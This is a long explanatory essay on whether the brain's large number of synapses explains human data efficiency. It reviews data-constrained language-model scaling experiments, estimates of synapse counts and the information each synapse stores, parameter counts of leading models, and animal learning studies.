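A large ensemble did best when its members were trained with about twice as many epochs and half as much weight decay as a single network. Each member could overfit a little, because averaging removed much of the harm. The team then estimated what would happen with an unlimited number of networks of unlimited size. The table shows the results, with data savings measured against the usual settings.

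| Method, with 200 million tokens | Projected best loss | Projected data saving | Saving by the best networks they trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 3.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Tuned regularisation, one network | 3.43 | 2.29 | 2.09 |
| Tuned regularisation and an ensemble | 3.17 | 5.17 | 3.75 |

The best ensemble they trained had five members with 1.4 billion parameters each. Projections beyond that depend on several formulas, each fitted to the results of the one before. Still, most of the projected saving had already appeared at sizes a university could afford to train.

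### The saving is a constant factor

The Stanford team repeated the work with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens, and fitted a curve to how each method's best loss falls as the text grows. The three methods' curves had nearly the same exponent, between 0.23 and 0.24, and levelled off at nearly the same loss, between 1.89 and 1.96.

If the exponents and the final losses are equal, each method reduces the text needed by a constant factor, however much text is available. An ensemble that needs a fifth as much text at 200 million tokens would also need a fifth as much at 200 billion. With any of these methods, halving the gap between the loss and its final value still takes 18 to 20 times as much text.

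This bears on Gwern's argument that a new training method could cut the data needed a thousandfold if it raised the data exponent. He is right that the Chinchilla runs couldn't rule that out. Those runs left out methods such as strong regularisation, repeated text and very large ensembles, but none of these three seems to have raised the exponent. The evidence is thin, because each curve covers only four amounts of text and the team expects the curves to be noisy. The experiment also didn't test Gwern's cycles of high and low learning rates.

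The extra parameters were also unnecessary after training. The team had an ensemble of eight networks generate new text, then trained one 300-million-parameter network on a mixture of that text and the original. Its loss was 3.36, which preserved 83% of the ensemble's advantage and was still below the limit projected for a single network of any size.

More surprisingly, the same method worked with a single teacher of the same size as the student. A 300-million-parameter network generated text, and a fresh network of the same design trained on that text and the original tokens roughly matched the 3.43 limit, without a larger network at any stage. A learner that can generate its own practice material may therefore gain as much from it as from unlimited growth, at least on this small scale.

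The largest data saving in the paper came from a network that had already been trained. The team took Llama 3.2, a Meta model with 3 billion parameters, and trained eight copies further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Averaged together, they scored 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while a single copy trained on the full 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%. The team puts the saving at 17.5 times. Part of it reflects poor settings in the comparison run, since just processing fewer examples before each update raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%.

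### How size and text interact

The Chinchilla formula adds one term for network size and another for the amount of text, so it predicts that extra text lowers the loss by the same amount in a small network as in a large one. Xu and colleagues tested this with five sizes of network, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and four amounts of text, from 100 million to 400 million tokens. They tuned the settings for all 20 combinations.

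Contrary to the prediction, going from 100 million to 400 million tokens lowered the loss more in the largest network (by roughly 0.44) than in the smallest (by roughly 0.26). A small network lacks the capacity to learn much of what is in the extra text, so it benefits less.

Their replacement, called SoftQ, puts both terms inside one bracket:

L = 0.306 + (39.3/N<sup>0.796</sup> + 92.4/U<sup>0.697</sup>)<sup>0.179</sup>

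N is the number of parameters and U the number of unique tokens, both in billions. When one term is much larger than the other, shrinking the smaller one barely reduces the sum. The researchers fitted SoftQ to the runs with up to 300 million tokens and used it to predict the five runs with 400 million. SoftQ's typical error was 0.006, compared with 0.031 for the Chinchilla formula.

SoftQ gives a second estimate of how much text unlimited size could save. A network of unlimited size trained on 200 million tokens has a size term of zero and a text term of 284. A finite network reaches the same loss if its two terms add up to 284. With 20 tokens per parameter, the usual compute-optimal ratio, that takes 109 million parameters and 2.2 billion tokens. Unlimited size therefore cuts the text needed by a factor of about 11, compared with at most 7 under the Chinchilla law.

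The factor of 11 depends heavily on which network is used for comparison. At 20 tokens per parameter, the size term makes up about four-fifths of the sum, so the smaller network has far too few parameters for this kind of training. SoftQ gives the same loss for a network with 217 million parameters trained on 490 million tokens. Compared with that better-balanced network, unlimited size reduces the number of tokens needed by a factor of only 2.5.

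For a network with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 200 million tokens, the formula predicts a loss of 3.10. Making the network about 70,000 times larger, with 100 trillion parameters, lowers the predicted loss to 3.05. Training the smaller network on about 17% more text would have the same effect. The Stanford formula also predicts very little improvement beyond 1.4 billion parameters, although the two teams used different network designs and training schedules.

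SoftQ is less reliable for large amounts of text. Xu and colleagues also fitted it to the Stanford runs and got very different constants. At 200 million tokens, the saving over a network with 20 tokens per parameter changes only from a factor of 11 to 14. If the smaller network had 15 trillion tokens, the first constants would give a saving of about 4 and the Stanford constants almost none. In both fits, size saves less as text becomes more plentiful.

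### The price of repetition

All these gains depend on training on the same text many times. After one pass through 100 million tokens, Xu and colleagues' smallest network had a loss of 4.87 and the largest 5.30, so the extra size made the result worse. With 16 to 32 passes and strong regularisation, the smallest network's loss was 3.62 and the largest's was 3.34. One pass gave each network only about 380 updates, too few to train a large one properly.

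Repetition has a cost that grows with size. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of networks with 15 million to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 epochs. They found that the Chinchilla formula worked for repeated text if they added a penalty for overfitting. In its simplest form the penalty is

P × R × N/U

where R is the number of passes after the first and P measures how easily the network overfits. Their more detailed versions fitted better and made the penalty grow faster than in proportion, both to the number of repeats and to the number of parameters per token.

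Raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut P by about 70%. In the simple formula, a network could then be a little over three times as large for the same penalty. One closely examined case, a network with 250 million parameters trained on 100 million tokens, has 2.5 parameters per token. A brain-sized network trained on 200 million tokens would have 500,000 parameters per token, so its penalty for each repeat would be 200,000 times larger.

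The formula assumes that weight decay stays the same as the network grows, so the severe penalty it predicts for a brain-sized network may not apply. The Stanford team raised weight decay with network size and saw no such penalty up to seven parameters per token. Xu and colleagues reached 14. Nobody knows whether stronger regularisation can keep preventing the penalty over the four or five orders of magnitude between those ratios and that of a brain-sized network.

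Lovelace and colleagues found that larger networks did better within the range they tested. For 500 million tokens and a fixed amount of computation, the Chinchilla formula gives 700 million parameters and ten epochs, while their own formula gives 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs. They trained both networks, and the larger one reached a lower loss, 2.88 against 3.02.

In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) estimated how much new text would match the benefit of repeated text, for networks with 14 million to 600 million parameters. The first repeats helped nearly as much as new text, but the total benefit levelled off as they added more repeats. It levelled off sooner when the network and its stock of text were both larger.

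For a fixed amount of text, however, the effects of network size in the fitted formula almost cancel out, so the maximum benefit from repeating the text is nearly the same for large and small networks. The formula's exponents are very uncertain, but the result gives no sign that large networks are especially good at learning from repeated text.

Qin and colleagues also tried paraphrasing, which people do when they explain something to themselves. At 20 tokens per parameter, it worked better than repetition for networks below about 50 million parameters and worse for those above about 190 million. The paraphrases came from another language model that had been trained on far more text, so the comparison favored paraphrasing.

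### Different training makes size more useful

The projected limits mean less than they could because the training methods behind them were not close to the best possible. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, improved on the Stanford method by changing the batch size, the amount of text a network processes before each update.

Min trained networks on a billion tokens and found that batches of 64 passages of text worked better than the more usual 512. Developers like large batches because they keep many chips busy at once. A smaller batch gives a noisier estimate of which way to adjust the parameters, and the noise seems to reduce memorising. With the smaller batches, the largest network, which had 1.5 billion parameters, could benefit from 20 epochs instead of 8. This resembles the theory Hinton mentioned, in which noisy spikes let the brain use more connections than its data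 would otherwise justify.

Smaller batches also changed how much size helped:

| Parameters | Best loss, batches of 512 | Best loss, batches of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 153 million | 3.416 | 3.332 |
| 474 million | 3.136 | 3.093 |
| 1.5 billion | 3.124 | 2.977 |

Increasing the network from 474 million to 1.5 billion parameters lowered the loss by only 0.012 with large batches, but by 0.116 with small ones. Someone who had tried only large batches would have concluded that making networks larger stops helping at about half a billion parameters.

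This is the best evidence in these experiments for Gwern's point that a limit on size may come from the training method. It also makes it risky to extrapolate from any single method, as the projected limit of 3.43 does. But the total improvement was modest, and batches smaller than 64 made the results worse again.

Min got a further improvement by cutting the documents into new sequences for each epoch, so that the network rarely trained on the same passage twice. Together with changes to how the network stores its vocabulary, this lowered the largest network's loss to 2.946 and made 32 epochs worthwhile. Xu and colleagues used a related method, hiding random tokens in the input during part of the training. This lowered the loss by about 0.006 in their smallest network and 0.03 in the two largest, and was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much text. So larger networks can gain more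 from better regularisation, though in this case the gain was small.

### A tenfold saving

The largest data saving on text of this size comes from an open competition, Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026). Entrants get 100 million tokens of web text, and the lowest loss on new text wins. The unlimited-computation category has hardly any limits on hardware or time.

The starting point in February 2026 was a network with 2.7 billion parameters and strong weight decay, which had a loss of 3.402. Averaging eight such networks lowered the loss to 3.264. In March, Q Labs announced that an ensemble of networks with 1.8 billion parameters each, 18 billion in total, had matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens while using a tenth of the data.

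Each network in the ensemble learned from the text and from the predictions of the network before it. Halfway through training, the networks began to run some of their middle layers several times for each token, which adds computation but no parameters.

The record was 3.045 by 19 March and 3.001 by 23 April. The April entry took 68 hours on 32 chips, about 350 times the computing time of the first baseline. A later method under the same rules achieved a saving of about 13-fold. It raises and lowers the learning rate in cycles, as Gwern recommends, but uses the cycles to collect varied networks for an ensemble, so it doesn't test his idea that cycles would lead one giant network to a much better solution.

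It is hard to say how much of the tenfold saving comes from size. In the category limited to one hour on eight chips, the record in early April was 3.227, from a network with 1.4 billion parameters. This network improved on the baseline by more than averaging eight copies of the baseline did, with about half the parameters of a single copy. The comparison is imperfect, because more than half of the baseline's parameters were outside the main body of the network, but better design clearly accounts for much of the progress.

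Q Labs found the same pattern as the Stanford team when it enlarged a single network. Without enough regularisation, a network with 1.4 billion parameters did better than one with 2.7 billion, but with heavy weight decay the larger network did better.

### Child-sized text

A hundred million tokens is about 75 million words, roughly what a child hears by age nine or ten at the BabyLM organisers' rounded-up rate. We can therefore reasonably ask how competent these networks are, as well as how low their loss is.

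Very large networks trained on very little text do badly by human standards. Xu and colleagues trained a network with 1.4 billion parameters on 100 million tokens. It got 28% right on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a short description. Guessing would get 25%, and people get about 95%. The network scored 60% on questions about everyday physical tasks, where guessing gets 50%, and 58% on simple science questions, where guessing gets 25%.

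The tests favour people in some ways, since a child has handled objects and watched what happens to them, while the network had only text. But these results don't support Gwern's suspicion that large networks might be more competent than their loss suggests. Networks with lower loss generally scored better on the tests. On three tests of science and everyday knowledge, for example, the Stanford team's best ensemble did about 9% better than their best network with the usual settings.

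The results are different for grammar. The BabyLM entries that beat a model trained on trillions of words were small networks, and the tests they beat it on lean towards grammar. The larger version of GPT-BERT, which won the second round in 2024, has about 120 million parameters. GPT-BERT learns from each sentence in two ways, by predicting the next token and by filling in hidden ones.

The organisers' report, *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024), describes a strong relationship between the computation used in training and the average score across 31 entries. Computation depends on the number of epochs (passes through the training text) as well as on network size, so this isn't evidence that size alone improves scores. In 2025 the organisers limited entrants to ten epochs, partly because children don't hear everything said to them repeated hundreds of times. The best 2024 entries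 also changed the training text, the training task or the network's design. Entries that learned from pictures as well as text failed to beat the organisers' baselines.

So a network far smaller than the brain can learn much of English grammar from about as many words as a child hears, but it doesn't learn most of the ordinary knowledge and reasoning that a ten-year-old has.

### What a brain-sized run would cost

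No published experiment comes close to the brain's ratio of connections to words. The largest single networks in the Slowrun had 27 parameters per token, and the 18-billion-parameter ensemble had 180. A network with 100 trillion parameters trained on 200 million tokens would have 500,000.

Computation isn't the main obstacle. At 6 operations per parameter per token, one epoch would take

6 × 10<sup>14</sup> × (2 × 10<sup>8</sup>) = 1.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations

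Sixteen epochs of the brain-sized experiment would take about 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations. Training the largest version of Llama 3.1 took about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>, roughly 20 times as many, which would be enough for more than 300 epochs of the experiment.

Memory is a bigger problem. The weights alone take up 200 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, or 400 terabytes at four bytes. Training also has to store the latest correction for each parameter and running averages of earlier ones. With common methods, the total is about 16 bytes per parameter, or 1,600 terabytes. Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI training, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the run would need at least 20,000 of them. Companies have clusters that large. Min notes that Meta reported using 32,000 chips for Llama 4.

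At 400 trillion operations a second per chip, 20,000 chips would finish one epoch in about four hours and all sixteen in under three days. Q Labs paid about $12 for 47 minutes on eight H100s, and at that rate the whole run would cost about $2.5 million. The real cost would probably be several times higher, because small batches seem to be important when text is scarce, and they would leave each chip with very little work to do between exchanges of data with the others.

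Training time would matter more with a large amount of text. Min estimates that a 70-billion-parameter network would need 340 million updates, taking over 22 years, to get nearly all the benefit from 10 trillion tokens, but warns that this is an extreme extrapolation. With 200 million tokens and Min's smaller batches, one pass through the text takes fewer than 800 updates.

Finding the right settings would cost more. Xu and colleagues tried 27 combinations of epochs, weight decay and learning rate for just one network on one amount of text. Doing the same with a brain-sized network would cost about $70 million, even at the optimistic price. Researchers could tune smaller networks and extrapolate, but they would be guessing at the best weight decay for a network 70,000 times larger.

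A company also has little reason to expect much from the experiment. According to the formulas from Stanford and from Xu and colleagues, the giant network would beat one with 1.4 billion parameters by about 0.05 at most. Gwern expects it to overfit unless the training method changes too. A good result with present methods would therefore be surprising and strong evidence for the argument from size, but a bad one would not refute Gwern's version.

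A smaller test could shrink both the network and the text while keeping the brain's ratio between them, much as Hinton did with handwritten digits. With a million tokens, 500,000 parameters per token comes to 500 billion parameters, and several companies already routinely train networks of that size. One pass through the text would take only 3 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations. But a million tokens is only what a child hears in a few months, at the lower estimates, and may be too little for any network to learn much language from.

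## Can a synapse be counted as a parameter?

The argument from size usually treats one synapse as one parameter. By that count, a brain with 100 trillion synapses is 20 times as large as a model with 5 trillion parameters. A synapse could be equivalent to far less than one parameter or far more. But the ratio matters less than one might expect, because extra size saves little data once a network is this large.

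### Where the 100 trillion comes from

Nobody has counted every synapse in a human brain. Researchers count the synapses in tiny samples under an electron microscope and scale up.

*Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* (2001) reports a direct count for the neocortex, which makes up most of the brain's outer sheet. The researchers chose one hemisphere at random from each brain and divided its neocortex into four regions. They counted synapses in small blocks of each region and multiplied the density by the region's measured volume. The average for five young men was 164 trillion synapses, with a standard deviation of about 28 trillion.

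The brains came from autopsies, so some synapses might have decayed before anyone preserved the tissue. To check, the researchers kept the brains of a dog, a cow and three pigs in similar conditions for two days. Synapse density fell by only 3.9%, which could have been due to chance.

*Aging and the human neocortex* (Pakkenberg, Pelvig and colleagues, 2003) gives a similar total of about 150 trillion synapses. These totals are for adults. At age one or two, synapses in the frontal cortex are about 50% denser than in adulthood, according to *Synaptic density in human frontal cortex*.

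Other estimates multiply the number of neurons by the average number of synapses on each, and they vary more:

- BioNumbers' *Number of synapses in cortex*, an entry in a database of biological measurements, gives 360 trillion. It assumes 29,800 synapses per neuron, but a note says that this number isn't in the source cited for it.
- AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, quotes an estimate of only 60 trillion for the cortex.
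- *On human nanoscale synaptome* halves the product, because each synapse joins two neurons and might otherwise count twice. Whether this is right depends on whether the average per neuron includes both incoming and outgoing connections.

The number of neurons also varies from person to person. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* describes a study of 94 Danes, whose neocortices each had between 14.7 billion and 32 billion neurons.

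The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, has most of the brain's neurons but few of its synapses, so the synapse count for the neocortex is close to the total for the whole brain. The brain has about 86 billion neurons, but only 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex, according to *The uniqueness of the human brain*. Most of the rest are in the cerebellum. Multiplying all 86 billion by 7,000 synapses gives 600 trillion, but AI Impacts points out that 7,000 is the average for the neocortex alone. Most neurons in the cerebellum are tiny granule cells that receive only four or five inputs each. They send their output mainly to perhaps 15 to 30 million much larger cells, which have roughly 200,000 synapses each, or 3 to 6 trillion in total.

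Software can now find synapses in much larger blocks of tissue. *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons* (Dorkenwald, Turner and colleagues, 2022) mapped a piece of mouse visual cortex measuring 250 by 140 by 90 micrometres. It contained 3.2 million synapses, or about a billion per cubic millimetre. At that density, a human neocortex of about half a litre would have 500 trillion synapses. The direct human count implies about a third of the mouse density, which is plausible because human neurons are larger and further apart.

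A range of 100 to 300 trillion covers most of these estimates, and 150 trillion has the best support.

### How much can a synapse store?

One way to compare synapses with parameters is by how many bits each can hold. For a synapse, that number depends on how many different strengths it can have.

Most synapses that excite a neuron are on a spine, a small bulb that is larger when the synapse is stronger. *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer and colleagues, 2015) compared 17 pairs of synapses in the rat hippocampus, an area involved in forming memories. In each pair, the same incoming fibre met the same branch of a neuron twice, so both synapses had received the same signals. If learning sets their strength precisely, their spines should be the same size. In a typical pair, the standard deviation of spine size was only 8% of the average.

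The largest spines were 60 times the size of the smallest. With that much variation within pairs, two sizes had to differ by about 17% before an ideal observer could reliably tell them apart. About 26 steps of 17% fit into a 60-fold range, and a choice among 26 values holds log<sub>2</sub> 26 = 4.7 bits.

Later estimates are mostly lower. Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, reanalysed the hippocampus data and found 24 sizes, which hold 4.1 to 4.6 bits. *Shannon Information of Synaptic Weights Post Induction of Long-Term Potentiation* reports five sizes, or 2 bits, in another part of the hippocampus. Karbowski and Urban (2023), in *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, collected measurements from several mammals, including humans, and estimated that a spine's volume or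 surface area holds 2 to 3 bits.

The mouse map suggests that the number could be as low as one bit. Dorkenwald and colleagues studied 160 pairs of synapses that joined the same two neurons, often on different branches. Each synapse's size looked like the sum of a small or large base size and a continuous variation. The two synapses in a pair usually had the same base size, but their continuous variations were unrelated. If their shared history of signals sets only the base size, each synapse stores about one bit of what the animal has learned. This pattern appeared in connections between neurons of one type, and the two distinct sizes disappeared when the researchers included a broader range of synapses.

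### How much can a parameter store?

A parameter usually takes up 16 bits of computer memory, but a network can't use all of them to store what it learns. To measure how many it can use, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained small language models on random strings of tokens (*How much do language models memorize?*, 2025). Random strings have no pattern, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. The better a model predicts a string, the fewer bits it takes to write the string down with the model's help, and the number of bits saved measures how much the model has stored.

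As the researchers added more strings, each model stored more until it reached a limit of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the memory used for each parameter from 16 bits to 32 raised the limit only from 3.51 to 3.83.

Other tests give lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites an estimate of 2 bits per parameter for made-up facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits for networks that memorised random labels.

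Multiplying bits by connections gives the total storage:

| System | Connections | Bits per connection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, low estimate | 100 trillion | 1 | 13 terabytes |
| Brain, direct count and Bartol's figure | 150 trillion | 4.7 | 88 terabytes |
| Model with 5 trillion parameters | 5 trillion | 3.6 | 2.3 terabytes |

By this measure the brain is about 6 to 39 times as large as the model, compared with 20 to 30 times if we count connections.

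The comparison favours the brain, because the figure for synapses measures how many sizes can be told apart, while the figure for parameters measures how much information researchers could retrieve. By the first standard, a 16-bit parameter would hold up to 16 bits. By the second, the limit is about 0.69 bits per synapse in a classic mathematical model of memory with on-off synapses, which *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* (Knoblauch, Körner and colleagues, 2014) uses as a starting point. But adding up synapses one at a time could miss some information, since *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* finds that groups of synapses can store information jointly.

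Hinton noted that the biggest chatbots know far more than any person, but a person also has far fewer facts to store, so this difference doesn't show that a synapse stores much less than a parameter. At 4 bits per token, 200 million words contain only about 0.13 gigabytes of information, which may be far less than a brain can hold.

So much capacity is a problem as well as an advantage. Morris and colleagues found that their models memorised text until they reached capacity, then began to learn more general patterns. A network with 100 trillion parameters could store a person's 200 million words more than 300,000 times over, so lack of space would never force it to generalise.

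### Why the count may exaggerate the brain's size

Two neurons can share several synapses, whereas in an artificial network one parameter normally sets the strength of the connection between two units. Among the neurons of one type that Dorkenwald and colleagues mapped, 1,960 synapses formed 1,735 connections, so there were only about 13% more synapses than connections. When they included inhibitory neurons, which reduce other cells' activity, 6,210 synapses formed 3,347 connections, or nearly two each. The true averages may be higher, because two neurons could also share synapses outside the mapped block. Still, counting connections instead of synapses probably doesn't reduce the total by much more than half.

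Many synapses don't last. Karbowski and Urban note that small spines can disappear within days, while large ones can persist for months or years. If only large synapses hold lasting knowledge, the number to count as parameters could be much lower. About 23% of synapses in the mouse map belonged to the large group, and the same share of 150 trillion would be about 35 trillion. But the map shows a single moment, so it doesn't show whether the large synapses are the ones that last. Losing synapses may also be part of learning, if the brain replaces useless connections with better ones.

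Synapses are also noisy. A parameter has the same value every time the network uses it, but a synapse often fails to pass on a signal. Bartol and colleagues calculated that a synapse that works 10% of the time would need about 1,300 signals, or 22 minutes at one signal a second, for its average response to be as precise as its size. The brain can partly make up for this noise by combining thousands of synapses at once.

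Noise could help the brain learn from little data. Bartol and colleagues compare this noise to dropout, a regularisation method that switches off random parts of an artificial network during training. Their comparison is close to the theory of noisy spikes that Hinton mentioned. If it is right, noise reduces how much each synapse stores but makes a brain with so many synapses less likely to overfit.

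Another difference is that artificial networks can use the same parameter in many places. A network that recognises images might learn one detector for vertical edges and apply it across the whole picture. If the detector covers a square of 10 by 10 points, it needs 100 parameters. Separate detectors at 40,000 places would need 4 million. The brain can't copy a synapse's strength from one place to another, so the visual cortex has to build a similar detector for each part of the visual field.

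This repetition inflates the brain's count, but probably not by much overall. The early visual areas, where it is most obvious, have only a few percent of the brain's synapses. The effect may be even smaller for language. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, uses the same parameters at every position in a text. The brain can also use the same synapses for each word, because people hear words one after another.

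Sharing also reduces the data needed for learning. A single photograph provides 40,000 training examples for a shared edge detector, but only one for each separate detector. If the brain learns such detectors from experience, it does so without this advantage, which makes its sample efficiency more impressive.

### Why the count may understate it

A neuron's branches, called dendrites, can combine nearby signals before they reach the cell body, so a neuron does more than add up its inputs. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021) measured how complicated this makes a neuron by training artificial networks to imitate a detailed computer simulation of one cortical cell. The networks needed five to eight layers to predict accurately when the cell would fire. When the researchers removed one type of receptor from the simulation, a much simpler network was enough.

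The researchers didn't test how many neurons it would take to imitate an artificial network, and that number might also be large. So their result doesn't show that each neuron is equivalent to a whole deep network, or that the brain is vastly larger than its synapse count suggests. Byrnes argues that much of a neuron's complexity may be useless. Engineers need a complicated physical model to describe a transistor exactly, but in a computer it just works as a switch.

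Most of the imitating network's parameters describe how that type of cell works, and the same description could serve for millions of similar cells. They don't store anything a particular person has learned. The number of settings that experience can change is more relevant to sample efficiency, and dendrites increase that number mainly by making each synapse's position on a branch matter.

The choice of which neurons to connect could add more information. In an ordinary artificial network, every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next, and training adjusts only the strengths, whereas the brain can also grow and remove synapses. If a synapse could connect to any of 10,000 nearby neurons, choosing one would store log<sub>2</sub> 10,000, or about 13 bits, nearly three times Bartol's figure for strength. The true number of bits is probably lower, because a fibre can connect only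 to cells it passes close to.

Knoblauch and colleagues simulated how the brain might come to connect the right neurons. New synapses appear at random, and repeated replay of a memory strengthens the ones that help to recall it. The others disappear and new ones grow elsewhere, so synapses gradually collect where they help with recall. In one small example, removing the useless connections reduced a network from 49 synapses to 28 without changing what it could recall. The researchers conclude that the brain may store much more in its pattern of connections than in their strengths.

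An artificial network can represent the same choice by setting unwanted connections to zero, but it still needs a parameter for each possible connection. A synapse in the right place could therefore be worth several parameters. Golubeva and colleagues' sparse network almost matched one with nearly eight times as many parameters, which gives a rough idea of how many.

A parameter count may also overstate how much of a model is comparable to a person. Li tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2026 and found that newer models knew about as many obscure facts as older ones of the same size, although models of a given size have become much better at reasoning. Storing facts evidently takes parameters, and training methods haven't reduced the number by much. If a model uses most of its parameters for facts like the year a bridge opened, it has fewer left for the language and reasoning it shares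 with people, but nobody knows how many it uses for each.

### How large are the leading models?

Many companies don't publish their models' sizes, so Li estimated them by testing the models on obscure facts. He wrote 1,400 questions, ranging from easy to extremely obscure, and first tested 93 models whose sizes are public, the largest of which is DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size raised the score by about 16 percentage points, so a score can be converted into a rough size.

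The highest estimate is 5.3 trillion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, with a 90% range of 1.7 to 17 trillion. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, it is 3.5 trillion, with a range of 1.1 to 11 trillion. These ranges may be too narrow, because only two of the models used to set the scale are large enough to guide estimates above a trillion. The method also underestimates models that often decline to answer. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.8 is only 236 billion, well below those for its predecessors, which Li attributes to more frequent refusals. Patel's figure of 5 trillion for a leading model is consistent with these estimates, but the true number could easily be three times higher or lower.

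Many of the largest models are also sparse, meaning they use only some of their parameters for each token. The usual design, a mixture of experts, divides parts of the network into many small sections, or experts. A small trained network called a router sends each token to a few of them. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters but uses only about 32 billion for each token. This lets the company build a much larger model without a matching increase in computation.

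A sparse model's total parameter count seems to be a better comparison with the brain than its active parameter count. Among the 41 sparse models Li studied, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in scores, compared with 41% for active parameters. Comparing the brain's synapses with only Kimi K2's active parameters would make the brain look about 3,000 times as large, which would be unfair because most of the brain's neurons are also quiet at any given moment.

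When data are scarce, a sparse model could still gain less than its total size suggests, because each expert learns only from the tokens it receives. Kimi K2 sends each token to 8 of 384 experts, so the average expert trains on one token in 48.

### How much of the argument survives?

A low estimate of the brain's size starts with 100 trillion synapses and halves that number to allow for duplicates. If each remaining synapse stores one bit and a parameter stores 3.6 bits, the synapses are equivalent to about 14 trillion parameters. A high estimate starts with 300 trillion synapses, each storing 4.7 bits in its strength and 13 bits in which neurons it connects. That is equivalent to about 1,500 trillion parameters. Neither estimate is a strict limit, and the high one leaves out dendrites.

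The table shows what the corrected Chinchilla law predicts for these sizes, starting from a model with 5 trillion parameters trained on 100 trillion tokens. The last column gives the share of a thousandfold human advantage that size would explain, on a logarithmic scale.

| Estimate of the brain's size | Equivalent parameters | Size compared with the model | Data saving | Share of a thousandfold gap |
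|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 14 trillion | 3 times | 2.3 | 12% |
| One parameter per synapse | 150 trillion | 30 times | 5.1 | 24% |
| High | 1,500 trillion | 300 times | 6.7 | 28% |
| Unlimited | no limit | no limit | 8.3 | 31% |

The high estimate of the brain's size is about 100 times the low one, but the data saving it gives is only about three times as large. The strong version of the argument fails even with the high estimate, if the scaling law holds that far. The weak version works with either estimate, though with the low one, size saves only a little more than half the data. If GPT-5.5 Pro is near the top of Li's range, it is already larger than the low estimate of the brain, and on that estimate size would explain none of the human advantage over it.

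Gwern's version depends more on how many parameters a synapse counts as, because he thinks a different training method would work only in a large enough network. The low estimate for the brain is just above 10 trillion parameters, the smallest size he proposes. If the brain is that small, leading models may already be almost large enough but lack the right training.

The number of parameters per synapse also affects what a brain-sized experiment would show. Training a network with 14 trillion parameters would take the memory of about 2,800 H100 chips, compared with 20,000 for one with 100 trillion. At the high estimate, a brain-sized network would need the memory of about 300,000, so an experiment with 100 trillion parameters could fail simply because the network was too small.

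## Do larger brains learn from fewer examples?

The number of examples an animal needs depends more on the task than on the size of its brain, even though brains range from about 150,000 neurons in a fruit fly to 86 billion in a person. If having many synapses lets a brain learn from little data, animals with larger brains should generally need fewer examples. There is also a theoretical reason to expect that adding synapses eventually makes learning worse.

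### When extra synapses get in the way

A parameter in an artificial neural network keeps its value between training steps, but a synapse's strength drifts even when the animal is learning nothing, because the synapse constantly replaces the molecules it is made of. *Fundamental bounds on learning performance in neural circuits* (Raman and O'Leary, 2018) analyzes how this drift affects networks of different sizes.

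They assume that a network gets feedback on its errors only now and then. Between rounds of feedback, some of the change in its synapses reduces the error. Some is stray change from mistakes in the learning rule, out-of-date feedback and the learning of other tasks. The rest is noise, which is each synapse's own random drift.

When a network has more synapses than a task needs, most random combinations of small changes to them hardly affect its output. The same total amount of stray change therefore does less damage when it is spread over more synapses. Adding synapses doesn't dilute noise in this way, because each new synapse adds noise of its own.

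The best size is roughly where the two are equal. When stray change is much larger than useful change, their formula for a network with several layers reduces to about

N<sub>best</sub> = (m/s)<sup>2</sup>

where m is the total distance that stray change moves the synapses between rounds of feedback, and s is the distance that noise typically moves one synapse. If m is 10 and s is 0.01, the best size is a million synapses. Halving the noise raises it to 4 million. Halving the stray change lowers it to 250,000, so a network with a more accurate learning rule benefits less from being large. In this theory, size partly makes up for a poor learning rule.

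Raman and O'Leary tested the theory by simulating networks that all learned the same task and started with the same errors. Even the smallest network was big enough to do the task perfectly. Larger networks learned faster and ended with fewer errors when there was no noise, but with a little noise in every synapse, performance improved with size up to a point and then got worse.

The larger networks needed fewer rounds of feedback, but each round covered all 1,000 examples in the task, so the simulations didn't test whether larger networks could learn from fewer distinct examples. Nobody has measured the stray change and noise in a real brain well enough to calculate its best size. The theory does suggest that duplicate synapses between pairs of neurons, which look redundant when we count connections, could make learning faster.

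### A maze in ten rewards

Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, left mice alone overnight with a dark maze of tunnels. The maze had 64 dead ends, and for ten thirsty mice, one dead end had water. The direct route to the water passed six junctions with three options at each, which makes 729 possible sequences of choices.

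All ten mice found the water within about 35 minutes. Their first trips from the entrance to the water could take hundreds of steps between junctions, but the rate of wrong turns fell by nearly two-thirds over the first ten rewards. Late in the night, about three-quarters of the trips were perfect. The researchers rotated the maze for four of the mice, and three went to the water before visiting the place where a scent trail would have led them. So experienced mice weren't just following a scent trail.

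Mice learn some standard laboratory tasks far more slowly than they learned the maze. Rosenberg and colleagues describe one in which a mouse turns a small steering wheel according to where a light appears. The task has only two possible answers, but after about 10,000 trials over several weeks, the mouse gets only two-thirds of the way from guessing to perfect performance. Learning the maze took about ten rewards.

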